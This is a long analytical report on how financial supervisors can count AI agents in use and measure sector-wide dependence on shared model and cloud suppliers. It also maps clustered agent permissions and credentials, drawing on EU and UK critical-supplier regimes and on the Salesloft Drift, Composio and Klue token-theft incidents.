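The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 FREE-AI report on responsible AI in finance proposed a repository of AI use across the sector. To show which firms share suppliers, the repository would need to record the supplier and model behind each deployment. It would also need to link entries from the same firm over time, even if the published version hid the firm's name. The EU already requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, but one contract can cover many agents or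 none.

Outside finance, US federal agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases, with exceptions for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. But each entry again covers a use case, which doesn't necessarily correspond to one agent, and a yearly list can miss an agent that staff build in March and retire in October.

A supervisor could reduce the burden of a register by requiring entries only for high-materiality systems. Based on the UK figures, firms would then file about one entry for every fourteen systems they have. The register would cover the failures most likely to hurt an individual firm, but it would miss minor tools, as logging by risk does. Firms would also have a reason to understate how important their systems are.

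Voluntary catalogues cost less but serve another purpose. In November 2026 the FCA launched an AI Spotlight Observatory with examples from more than 200 organisations. Firms apply to join, and visitors can ask for demonstrations of the products. This gives firms an incentive to list their successes, so a supervisor can't use the catalogue to work out how common a kind of agent is or how often it fails. Its common taxonomy, which separates use cases from implementations, could still be useful in a compulsory register.

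### Usage data from model providers

Model providers can observe what agents do, whereas a survey records what firms remember or believe. A provider's logs can show how often a customer's software calls the model, which version of the model it uses, and which tools the model calls, and can reveal changes within hours. Anthropic used such data in a study of agents' autonomy published in 2026.

The main limitation is that each provider has data only on its own traffic. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. A study of Anthropic's traffic would therefore miss about two thirds of those firms, and a study of OpenAI's would miss about a quarter.

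A supervisor also cannot add the providers' customer numbers together. Since 76% and 57% add up to 133%, at least 33% of the firms must use both OpenAI and Google. If each provider reported a total without naming its customers, the supervisor would count those firms twice. If the providers named their customers, they would have to use the same name for each firm, and they would disclose commercially sensitive information. Some ways of combining usage data reveal less, but they need the providers' cooperation.

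Some traffic is hidden even from the model's developer. When a bank reaches a model through a software vendor or a cloud company, the developer may see only the intermediary's account. Developers also can't see how organisations use downloaded models. The Cambridge survey found that 15% of financial firms used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download them.

Providers also lack context, as when their filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators, and they may never learn whether a payment an agent requested went through. Usage data is therefore good for detecting changes in agents' behaviour after a model update, but a supervisor would usually need the firms' own records to find out what harm resulted.

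### Observing agents from outside

Researchers can collect some data on agents without asking anyone's permission. Public code repositories show which connectors and agent frameworks developers build into their software, and how quickly a new version spreads. Internet scans send simple requests to many addresses and record which servers reply, so they can find tool servers left open to the public. A scan can give a partial answer to an urgent question faster than a survey can, such as how many exposed servers run a connector with a newly discovered flaw.

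These methods work poorly for a sector like UK finance, because most of its agents are out of public view. The most common uses in the UK survey were office productivity and coding, which typically take place on internal networks. Outsiders are more likely to notice agents that talk to customers, but only 16% of firms had automated such communication. Public code also doesn't show how much an agent is used, since a developer may publish a project that nobody uses, or a bank may copy one privately and run it thousands of times. Counts of public accounts can also mislead, as they did on Moltbook.

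Public statements sometimes include figures that the other routes don't provide. Simon Bullers, the Bank of England's chief technology officer, described its use of AI at an industry discussion. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000 agents. But organisations choose what to announce, and are unlikely to mention that they have just withdrawn a faulty agent.

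### Making records match

To combine information from these routes, a supervisor must be able to tell when two records refer to the same thing. Different definitions can make this impossible. In the 2026 UK survey, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. Lewis Silkin compares this with 2024, when foundation models made up 17% of use cases. The increase is surely real, but the two categories overlap without being identical, and neither shows how many of the systems are agents. Asking firms whether their software plans, uses tools and repeats would separate agents from assistants more reliably than asking whether they have "agentic AI".

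Firms may also name the same supplier differently. One might write "AWS", another "Amazon", and another "Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL", the legal entity that the UK Treasury has designated as a critical supplier to finance. A computer would treat these as three suppliers unless somebody matched them. Finance already solves part of this problem with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company. The code would not distinguish between two models from the same company, so a record also needs the exact model version.

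Records should also show whether the firm buys from the supplier directly. Suppose one insurer has a contract with a model provider and another uses the same model through a claims-software vendor. If the second insurer reports only the vendor, the records will not show that both use the same model. The consortium's group on concentration risk has been working with an industry resilience body on ways to make these supply chains more transparent.

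Surveys also need to define the reporting firm consistently. In the 2024 UK survey, international banks answered only for their UK operations, but in a global study the head office of one of these banks might answer for the whole group. Combining the two would count the UK operations twice.

Finally, all the records should describe the same day. If one insurer moves from Model A to Model B in May, a survey in March and another in July will both be correct, but a combined list will show the insurer using both models at once. A supervisor can avoid this by asking every organisation to list the agents it had in use on 30 June. Collecting each agent's start and retirement dates is better still, because the supervisor can then work out which agents were in use on any day.

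### Counting firms, systems or relationships

The choice of unit can change which supplier looks most important, even when records are perfectly matched. For example, a count of relationships between firms and model suppliers includes each pair once, whether the firm uses that supplier for one system or many.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large bank: systems | 18 | 1 | 1 |
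| First insurer: systems | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second insurer: systems | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Broker: systems | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Share of the 25 systems** | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| **Share of the 4 firms that use it** | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| **Share of the 7 relationships** | 14% | 57% | 29% |

Supplier A provides 18 of the 25 systems, but all 18 belong to one bank. Supplier B provides only five, yet all four firms use it. If A fails, the bank will be in serious trouble and the other firms won't be affected. A failure at B will cause a problem at all four firms on the same day, though perhaps a small one. A supervisor worried about the bank should look at each supplier's share of systems, and one worried about simultaneous failures should look at the share of firms using each supplier.

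The share of relationships is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how many suppliers each firm uses. If the bank began using two more suppliers for minor tasks, the number of relationships would rise to nine and B's share would fall from 57% to 44%, even though all four firms would depend on B as much as before.

The cloud figures in the two large surveys are therefore not directly comparable, although they look similar. The UK survey found that the top three suppliers had 79% of relationships, while the Cambridge survey found that the top three served more than 80% of financial firms. In the example, the same supplier has 57% on the first measure and 100% on the second. The UK figure could therefore be 79% even if nearly every respondent used at least one of the three largest cloud companies.

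None of these units is the individual agent. A count of firms with agents would treat the Bank of England, which has 2,000 agents, the same as a broker with one. If agents were counted instead, the Bank would count 2,000 times as much as the broker, even if most of its agents only help staff draft documents.

A supervisor doesn't have to choose a unit in advance if it collects one row for each link between a deployment and a supplier, recording the firm, the model version, the importance of the work and the dates. It can use these rows to calculate every share in the table and, later, other shares such as the proportion of important systems that rely on each supplier, but it can't recover the rows from published percentages.

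## Measuring dependence on shared suppliers

A supervisor that has a record of each link between a deployment and a supplier can combine the records into a dependency graph, which shows which suppliers each deployment relies on, directly or through other suppliers. The supervisor can then estimate how many of a sector's agents would stop if a given supplier failed.

### Building the graph

The graph has a point for each deployment and each supplier's product, and an arrow from each point to whatever it relies on. The suppliers form layers, with application vendors at the top, followed by connectors, models, clouds and hardware. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain similarly, into applications, pre-trained models, training data, computing infrastructure and hardware. The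 report has no separate layer for connectors, but a graph of agent deployments needs one because agents act through other systems.

Suppose an insurer buys its claims agent from Vendor P. The insurer's inventory shows that the agent comes from Vendor P, the vendor's records show that it uses Model A, and the model's developer can confirm that Model A runs on Cloud B. Another insurer built its own agent and buys access to Model A directly. A third runs a downloaded model on servers rented from Cloud B. These insurers have contracts with three different companies, but all of their agents will stop if Cloud B fails.

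To find out whom a failure would affect, the supervisor removes one supplier from the graph, marks everything that can't work without it, and does the same for each newly marked point until nothing else fails. This works only if the records state which suppliers can replace each other. Otherwise, an agent that plans with Model A and checks its work with Model C would look the same on the graph as one that can switch between the two models, even though the first stops if either model fails and the second stops only if both do.

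### Why indirect suppliers stay hidden

The FSB uses the term "nth-party" for a company further down a supplier's supply chain. A firm usually has no contract with such a company and no right to question it. For example, many financial firms depend on chip makers only through their cloud suppliers. Open-source software and downloaded models are even harder to trace, because a firm may use them without any formal contract. The FSB considers these supply chains among the hardest areas to assess, partly because firms have little ability to monitor AI companies.

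Firms' labels can also hide a supplier. When firms modify a model obtained from outside, some record it as third-party and others as "internally developed". The second label leaves the original developer out of the graph, even though a flaw in the original model may remain in the modified version.

Asking the vendors is often more efficient. If five vendors supply forty insurers, five complete answers identify the missing dependencies for all forty, and the vendors know which models they use. But a financial supervisor may have no authority over a software vendor, and the surveys the FSB reviewed generally didn't question AI suppliers. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium's work with an industry resilience body is a cooperative alternative.

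Supervisors can use outages to check the graph. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. After an event like this, a supervisor could ask every firm which of its agents stopped and compare the answers with the graph. If an agent stopped unexpectedly, the graph is probably missing an arrow for one of its dependencies.

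Outages can reveal dependence that nobody has recorded. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This finding suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT to affect the market, but it doesn't show which ones.

### Two measures of concentration

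The top-three share is the combined share of the three largest suppliers in a layer. It is easy to calculate and explain, but very different markets can have the same top-three share.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index takes account of every supplier. It is the sum of their squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share, written as a fraction, and n is the number of suppliers. The index H is 1 if one supplier has everything and 1/n if all suppliers have equal shares. H is also the probability that two agents picked at random, with replacement, rely on the same supplier and are therefore exposed to the same supplier's failures. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

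Suppose five vendors each supply 20% of the agents in a sector. Four of them use Model A and the fifth uses Model B, and both models run on the same cloud.

| Layer | Shares of agents | Top-three share | Calculation | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors | 20% each | 60% | 5 × 0.2² | 0.20 |
| Models | 80% and 20% | 100% | 0.8² + 0.2² | 0.68 |
| Cloud | 100% | 100% | 1² | 1.00 |

The sector has five equal suppliers at the contract level. At the model layer, it is as concentrated as a sector with about 1.5 equal suppliers, and at the cloud layer it has only one supplier.

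If each vendor uses a single model, the index is at least as high at the model layer as at the vendor layer, because merging two shares never reduces the sum of squares. It can be lower at the model layer if vendors use several models. For example, if a sector buys every agent from one vendor, and that vendor divides its agents equally among ten models, the index is 1.00 at the vendor layer and 0.10 at the model layer.

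Competition authorities usually express shares as percentages, which multiplies the index by 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800, or 0.18, as highly concentrated. The five equal vendors would exceed that. But the threshold is meant to identify mergers that might reduce competition, not to measure how many simultaneous failures a sector can withstand, so a supervisor shouldn't use it as a safety limit.

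A supervisor with incomplete data can still calculate a range for the index. If the top three suppliers have 79% of a market, as in the UK survey's cloud figures, the index could be from about 0.21, if those three are equal and the others are tiny, to about 0.62, if one supplier has nearly all of the 79%. Similarly, if three of the five vendors use Model A and the other two won't name their models, the index at the model layer is between 0.44 and 1.00. Leaving those two vendors out would make the sector appear to rely entirely on Model A.

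Data on public services are often this incomplete. The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) quotes Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science and technology, as saying that Amazon and Microsoft account for as much as 80% of the cloud services the British government buys. She added that officials don't know exactly how dependent the government is. If 80% is right, the index is at least 0.32, no matter how the two companies split that share. The 80% figure covers all cloud services, so it doesn't show how much the government's agents depend on either company.

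The index can understate dependence when an agent needs two suppliers in the same layer. If every agent needs both Model A and Model C, a supervisor might count half of each agent toward each model and get an index of 0.50, even though a failure of either model would stop all the agents. In such cases the supervisor should report the share of agents that each supplier's failure would stop, even if these shares add up to more than 100%.

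### Weighting by importance and replacement time

Some agents matter far more than others, so the supervisor can weight each one by how much work would stop without it and how long the firm would need to replace its supplier if that supplier failed.

Suppose 40 insurers each have one claims agent. Model A runs 32 of these agents, which handle 100 claims a day each. Model B runs the other eight, which belong to larger insurers and handle 400 claims a day each. The vendors that use Model A have tested a replacement and can switch in two days. Switching away from Model B would take 14 days.

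| Measure | Model A | Model B | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 32 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 0.68 |
| Claims handled each day | 3,200 (50%) | 3,200 (50%) | 0.50 |
| Claims delayed before replacement | 6,400 (12.5%) | 44,800 (87.5%) | 0.78 |

By number of agents, Model A looks like the main risk. A permanent failure of Model B would delay seven times as many claims.

The supervisor should publish the number of delayed claims as well as the index, because the index would stay at 0.78 even if all the replacement times doubled. It should also question the two-day estimate. One vendor may be able to switch in two days if the other model's developer has spare computing capacity, but four vendors switching on the same morning may have to wait. There should therefore be two estimates, one for a vendor switching alone and one for all the vendors switching together.

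Claims per day can't be used to weight agents that trade shares or answer customers. A supervisor would probably have to weight those agents by firms' ratings of their importance, which are less comparable. The FSB warns that a service's importance varies greatly between firms and over time, so firms need to reassess it periodically.

### The FSB's indicators

The FSB's October 2025 report lists indicators that authorities could use to judge how critical AI services are, how concentrated their supply is and how easily firms could switch to alternatives.

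| Area | Indicators | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and suppliers; number of critical third-party applications; AI services in firms' recovery plans and in banks' maps of their critical operations | Firms may rate similar work differently |
| Concentration | Number of services, and of critical services, that depend on one supplier or closely connected suppliers; market shares in models, hardware, infrastructure and data; exposure to particular countries; dependencies that firms discover through checks on suppliers | Indirect suppliers may be missing |
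| Substitutability | Cost and performance of widely used services; estimated cost and time of switching; number of competitive suppliers; number of firms using systems whose layers come from one company | A model that does well on public tests may not work with a firm's own tools and instructions |

The FSB also suggests measuring how many systemically important firms use third-party AI for critical operations, and what share of the sector's assets these firms hold. These figures help identify cases where a failure at a few firms could hurt the whole financial system.

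Authorities had made limited progress with such measures by early 2025, when the FSB surveyed its members. It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Among AI-related risks, they had made the most progress on supplier dependence, often because they already had rules for monitoring outside suppliers. Several judged concentration by looking at which suppliers firms used most. Only a few seemed to be assessing criticality, and the FSB found little evidence that authorities were studying substitutability in depth.

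In the insurance example, an authority that stopped there would have only the first row of the table and conclude that Model A was the greater danger. Switching time therefore deserves priority in the next surveys. Respondents recommended limiting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one authority credited its very high response rate to a simple questionnaire. In a short survey, authorities could ask firms which model each important agent uses, how long a replacement would take and when they last tested one.

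### How the EU finds critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for digital services from outside suppliers, including services that don't directly support a critical function, as Libnanews' *Banks* explains. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to identify suppliers that matter to the whole sector.

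ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities first collected the data from the registers, then assessed how critical each supplier of information and communications technology (ICT) was. They notified the suppliers they had provisionally selected and gave them six weeks to submit a reasoned objection, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The authorities then made their final designations.

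The assessment uses four criteria, set out in Article 31 of the Act:

- how seriously a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use it and their total assets;
- how important those firms are to the financial system, and how closely they are connected to others;
- how far firms' critical or important functions ultimately depend on the same supplier, whether directly or through subcontractors;
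- how hard the supplier would be to replace, given the alternatives and the cost, time and risk of moving data and work.

Under the third criterion, the authorities could in principle designate a model developer even if most banks reached its model through other companies, but they would need to know about those indirect links. Firms have to list subcontractors only if the subcontractors underpin services for critical or important functions, so the registers may omit the developer of a model behind an agent that doesn't support such a function. The standard form also has no category specifically for AI models, so a contract for access to a model would probably appear as a cloud or software service.

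The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, including cloud, data-centre and network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom are among them. The list includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Some of the designated companies sell access to models through their clouds, so oversight of those cloud services might cover part of the supply of models.

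Some suppliers can't appear on the list, however important they are. RegTech Analyst explains that the rules exclude financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms, suppliers that serve only their own group or country, and certain providers already under central-bank oversight. A supervisor should still include these suppliers in a dependency graph. If a large bank let twenty smaller banks use its agent platform, a failure of that platform would affect all twenty.

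The Act requires the authorities to update the list every year. Libnanews's account of the priorities that the European Central Bank (ECB) published on 19 November 2026, a year and a day after the first list, mentions only that list. The data behind the list may improve. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines that require firms to register suppliers of non-digital services too. The Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) reports that firms may merge this register with their DORA register, which could add contractors whose work doesn't count as a digital service to the data. The guidelines have no application date yet.

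Once the authorities have designated a supplier, one of them leads its oversight, examines how it manages risk and makes recommendations. The supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order firms to suspend or end their use of the service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

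The Act also produces data on failures. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the EU authorities' first annual report on incidents. The one-third figure supports paying direct attention to suppliers, but it covers technology in general, so we can't infer from it how often suppliers cause agents to fail.

### The UK's critical third parties

By law, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and kinds of firms that use them.

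The process usually begins with a recommendation from a financial regulator. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains that the Treasury then writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond, and that the Treasury decides within another three months. The Treasury also tells the supplier which of its services are "material" and therefore subject to more detailed rules.

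The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the UK-facing companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These include suppliers of investment software and payment services. None of the nine is primarily an AI model developer.

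The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA now jointly oversee these suppliers. Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* reports that they can set enforceable requirements for testing resilience, reporting incidents and supplying information. But they oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. The Treasury gives "certain technology platforms" as an example, which leaves it unclear whether the models that cloud companies host are included.

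The two regimes differ most in how they select suppliers. The EU applies common criteria to registers from thousands of firms, so it can find a supplier that nobody had thought to investigate. The UK process depends more on regulators recognising a supplier's importance and recommending it. It can also focus on a particular service. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, but the law sets no maximum, so it could add a model developer later.

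Both regimes are limited to finance. Hospitals and energy companies may rely on the same clouds and models as banks, but a financial regulator's graph won't include those organizations. If a cloud supplier had to choose which customers to restore first, banks and hospitals might compete for capacity that each had assumed would be available.

### Which remedies reduce the risk

A firm can arrange a second supplier for its agent to switch to if the first one fails. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* summarises work by the FCA and the Bank of England on AI tools for cyber defence. According to that work, orchestration layers, which are software that coordinates tools from several vendors, can reduce a firm's early dependence on one model or vendor. An orchestration layer could also help the claims agent, but it would be another dependency, and a shared one if many insurers chose the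 same product.

A second supplier helps only when it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose two models are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both will be down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A firm could pay for two models and still get little protection from the failures it most wanted to avoid.

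The shared cause can also be political. Onwurah pointed to White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. A British insurer that used one company's model as the fallback for the other's would have had no protection against those decisions. This is a good reason to record exposure to particular countries, as the FSB suggests. Two models can also make similar mistakes without sharing a supplier, and the graph can't detect this.

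A firm that downloads a model can keep a copy and run it on its own machines, which the FSB says can reduce dependence on particular providers. The firm still needs chips and people who can maintain the system. If forty insurers downloaded the same model, they would also share any flaw in it.

Spreading demand may also push firms towards less reliable suppliers. Suppose forty insurers each run one agent, all on the same model, which fails one day a year. Together they lose 40 agent-days a year, all on the same day. If they instead split equally among four weaker models that each fail two days a year, on different days, they lose 80 agent-days a year, but no more than ten agents fail at once.

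Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If each stopped agent does the same harm, spreading demand doubles the total. If harm grows with the square of the number stopped, perhaps because insurers compete for the same temporary staff, the single model causes 40² = 1,600 units of harm a year and the four models cause 8 × 10² = 800, so spreading demand halves the total. A supervisor has more reason than an individual insurer to accept weaker suppliers, since the insurer is harmed mostly by its own outages. The FSB notes that large suppliers can improve firms' security and resilience, and that using too many suppliers can make systems complex and hard to manage.

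A tested exit plan avoids some of these drawbacks, because the firm can stay with the best supplier until it has to leave. The firm should run the agent's real tasks on the replacement and measure how long it takes to reconnect the agent's tools, adjust its instructions and check its results. Without this test, the supervisor has no reliable estimate of how long a replacement would take. The ECB intends to review banks' dependence on cloud providers in 2027–29, including their ability to maintain or restore critical functions when a supplier can no longer provide them. A supervisor could go further and have many firms rehearse their exits on the same day to check whether the replacement suppliers have enough capacity for all of them.

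Direct oversight is most useful where firms have no realistic alternative, as in the chip and cloud layers. It can make a failure less likely or shorter, but it leaves the sector just as concentrated. It might even increase concentration if firms treated designation as an endorsement. The British minister responsible has tried to prevent this. In a letter reproduced in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), she wrote that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability, and that firms keep their own responsibilities.

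Form3, one of the suppliers that the Treasury designated in November, runs its payment services on several clouds at once so that they continue if one cloud fails, but its customers still depend on Form3. Adding a second supplier in one layer can leave the concentration in another layer unchanged, so a supervisor should recalculate the whole graph after each remedy.

It makes sense for most firms to test replacements for their most important agents first, and to pay for a second supplier only where the graph shows that its dependencies are separate from the first supplier's. Firms can do much of this without new legal powers, but their vendors need to disclose which models and clouds they use.

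## Finding permissions that cluster

The dependency graph shows which agents would stop if a supplier failed, but not what an intruder could do after breaking into that supplier. The agents might keep working normally while the intruder used their credentials to read customer files or issue payments. To estimate this risk, a supervisor needs a second graph that links each credential to the agents that use it and the systems it lets them read or change.

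### How agents receive permissions

Many agents get their permissions from a user, as when an employee connects an agent to her work mailbox by clicking "allow" on a consent screen. Most online services handle this through OAuth, a standard that lets people give software access to an account without sharing their password. The service issues an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key, and often a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens.

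The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026) explains that an OAuth grant doesn't end when an employee changes her password or leaves the company. It cites a survey in which 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor such grants at scale and 33% tracked them by hand, for example in spreadsheets. The survey came from a security vendor, which benefits if the problem looks serious.

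Customers can delegate to agents too. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what consents it has and what it may do.

Other agents use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, or an API key, a fixed string that identifies a customer to a supplier. A connector supplier may store tokens and keys for thousands of customers and use them whenever an agent requests to read or change something. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, points out that resetting an employee's password after a breach may not disable such a token. He advises investigators to trace who granted the access, which software account received it and what data that account accessed.

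### Permission granted, permission used and authority intended

DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes what an agent can access from what it is meant to do, which can be much narrower, as with the claims agent's payment right. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, makes the same distinction in its advice to companies and recommends backing written instructions with technical limits and approval steps. Logs add a record of what the agent has actually done.

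For the claims agent, a comparison might look like this:

| Right | Granted | Used in the past year | Intended | What the insurer should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the claimant's policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| Read unrelated customers' policies | Yes | Yes | No | Investigate, then restrict it |
| Issue payments | Yes | No | No | Remove it |
| Open emergency claims after a flood | Yes | No | Yes | Keep it, and record why |
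| Read garages' repair invoices | No | No | Yes | Grant it, or the agent may work from incomplete data |

The insurer can find the granted and used rights in system settings and logs, but the agent's owner has to write down the intended ones, because no system records them automatically.

### Building and querying the graph

The permission graph has points for suppliers, credentials, agents, systems and organisations. Arrows link each supplier to the credentials it stores, each credential to the agents that use it and the systems it opens, and each system to its organisation. Each arrow from a credential to a system also needs a label giving the exact right and the dates it was granted and last used. Most of this information comes from the permission and credential fields in firms' inventories.

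To find which credentials and suppliers have the widest reach, the supervisor starts from each one, follows every arrow that leads to a system, and counts the different systems that someone who controlled that credential or supplier could change. The supervisor then sorts the results.

Suppose 30 of the 40 insurers in a sector install the same connector and give it write access to their policy databases and payment systems. Each insurer issues its own token, and the supplier stores all 30.

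| Starting point | Insurers reached | Systems it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One insurer's token for the connector | 1 | 2 |
| One insurer's administrator key | 1 | 15 |
| A claims vendor's service accounts | 8 | 8 |
| The connector's supplier | 30 | 60 |

Each of the 30 insurers sees two exposed systems and may reasonably accept the risk. Across the sector, though, one supplier stores credentials for 60 of the 80 policy databases and payment systems. Ranking credentials individually would miss this, because the administrator key would be at the top and each of the connector's tokens near the bottom. To find it, the supervisor has to group credentials by who stores them.

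The figure of 60 is right only if an intruder needs nothing more than the tokens. If ten of the insurers require their own staff to approve every change, an intruder at the supplier could change only 40 systems without help.

A second query is for finding rights that are dangerous only in combination. An insurer might let one agent change customers' bank details and another release payments, so that neither agent can divert money alone. If both agents work through the same connector, its supplier has both rights. The supervisor lists every right each supplier has at each insurer and checks each list for pairs known to be dangerous.

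Sector totals don't show how often two permissions occur together at the same insurer. If the connector can change bank details at 20 of the 30 insurers and release payments at 16, it could have both rights at anywhere from six to 16 of them. The supervisor needs each insurer's records to find the actual number. Staff who approve agents' actions have a similar difficulty. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that list each agent's tools separately, so nobody sees the full chain when one agent triggers another. The paper's list of threats was developed with generative AI and reviewed by an expert, so it describes possible failures without measuring how often they occur.

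The third query lists the rights that agents have been granted but have not used. A firm can run this alone, but it may not know whether an unused right is pointless or just rarely needed, like the right to open emergency claims after a flood, and other firms' records can help it tell. If 27 of the 30 insurers have never released a payment through the connector, its supplier probably requests that right by default and could stop doing so for everyone.

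### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts at other companies, including Salesforce, whose software holds customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Because the tokens were valid, the thief didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

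The intruder had reached Salesloft months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that investigators traced the intruder's activity between March and June to the company's account at GitHub, a site for storing code. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud account and took the tokens. When CyberScoop covered Salesloft's explanation, the company still hadn't said why it kept the tokens there.

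According to Krebs on Security (2025), the stolen tokens worked for Salesforce and hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The same outlet's 2026 article says that the thief accessed the Salesforce data of more than 700 organisations, a stronger claim than Google's. Salesloft advertised more than 5,000 customers, but they may not all have used Drift, so we can't calculate what share of Drift's customers the theft affected.

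The warnings came from suppliers and from Google. On 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, Salesloft announced it had detected a security issue. It worked with Salesforce to revoke Drift's tokens and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security notes that Salesloft didn't say in this alert that anyone had stolen tokens. Google's researchers described the thefts on 26 August, when Salesloft still believed that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later the researchers found that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

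On 20 August, a combined view would have listed the organisations that had connected Drift and every service they had connected it to, so the wider revocation could have started eight days sooner. It wouldn't have prevented the access to email on 9 August or revealed an intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account.

Before the thefts, the same view would probably have shown Drift among the connectors with the widest reach. That would have given a supervisor or a group of customers a reason to ask Salesloft how it protected its tokens, though we don't know whether the answer would have exposed the weakness. Salesforce and Google could each see Drift's connections to their own services, but neither could see the full set.

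The case offers little evidence about how AI agents behave. The thief used the tokens directly, without needing the chat agent, so ordinary connected software poses the same risk. Agents add to this risk because connecting them to more systems makes them more useful.

### Two similar cases from 2026

Composio, which sells connectors for AI agents, disclosed on 21 May 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. Metorial's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says the breach affected more than 5,000 connections to GitHub accounts. According to Hatz AI, a customer, Composio said the leaked connections were 0.3% of its active connections. If the two figures count roughly the same thing, Composio had well over a million active connections, so the theft could have been far larger.

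Some victims of the breach were customers of Composio's customers. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) explains that Hyperagent used Composio to link its product to outside data sources. Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach had affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers. Those customers had connected their accounts through Hyperagent and may never have heard of Composio.

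The second case, at the market-research platform Klue, had less to do with AI but followed the Drift pattern closely. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that on 11 June attackers got in with an old credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They stole the tokens that connected Klue to customers' accounts at Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. Klue alerted its customers on 13 June without saying which ones the breach affected. Three days later, staff at one customer, the security company Huntress, began receiving extortion emails.

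At least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the Klue breach had affected them (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). Competitors often buy the same specialist tools, so one supplier's tokens can give access to many firms in the same industry. The query for unused rights might also have helped, but only if Klue had run it, because customers couldn't see the forgotten credential.

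### How fast agents are gaining tools that can act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that tools for taking actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. This often-quoted figure, which Srikumar and Nguyen describe as a share of tools, suggests that permissions like these are spreading quickly, but it doesn't measure actions or permissions.

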